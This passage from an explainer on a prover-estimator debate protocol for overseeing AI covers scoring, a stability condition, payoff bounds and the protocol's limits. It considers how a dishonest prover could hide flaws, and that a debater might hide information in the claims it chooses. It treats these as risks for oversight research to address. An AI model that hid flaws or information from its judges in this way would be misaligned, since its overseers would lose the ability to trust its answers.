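5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

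For example, suppose the estimator gives the original claim a probability of 0.9 and the prover says this is too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims imply only 0.6, the prover gains 0.3 points multiplied by that round's weight. The weights grow each round so that an honest prover who catches the estimator in an inconsistency recovers all its earlier losses.

A dishonest prover gains little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Suppose it makes ten claims and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the error in the next round is about 0.01. The prover earns points only for errors whose direction it can predict, and an honest estimator can keep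 these small without working out whether any particular claim is true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can secure a minimum payoff against any estimator if it can answer the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. Second, for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each round has few claims. The prover therefore gets the highest payoff by answering correctly, and a designer could use its average payoff to check whether training had worked. That check would work poorly in Young's game, where payoffs hardly change when sharing collapses.

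Stability limits how much small errors can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

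The minimum payoff for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds after the opening one. With three such rounds, it is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and 1/100,000,000 if ρ = 100, which would be hardly detectable in training. An honest prover who knows only fragile arguments may therefore lose. The protocol's protection against false answers does not depend on stability, so it should fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

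The order of moves matters here for a different reason than in Young's game. The guarantee applies to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then picks its best reply. The prover must commit first, because the proof constructs an estimator to match a particular prover. Training would therefore have to let the estimator adapt fully to each version of the prover.

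Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their guarantee covers only average payoffs, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular question. Human judges may make systematic errors, and a debater might hide information in the claims it chooses. The proof also allows the estimator about eight times more computation with each additional claim per round, which is awkward because stable arguments often rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

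Because the game is zero-sum, the prover and estimator cannot both gain from hiding an error, but they also have nothing to gain from a joint answer. The estimator can contribute what it knows only through the probabilities it assigns. If the prover in the hospital's case knows the pharmacology and the estimator knows the law, the estimator can assign a low probability to the claim that the treatment is legal, but it has no turn to explain which license the hospital would need.
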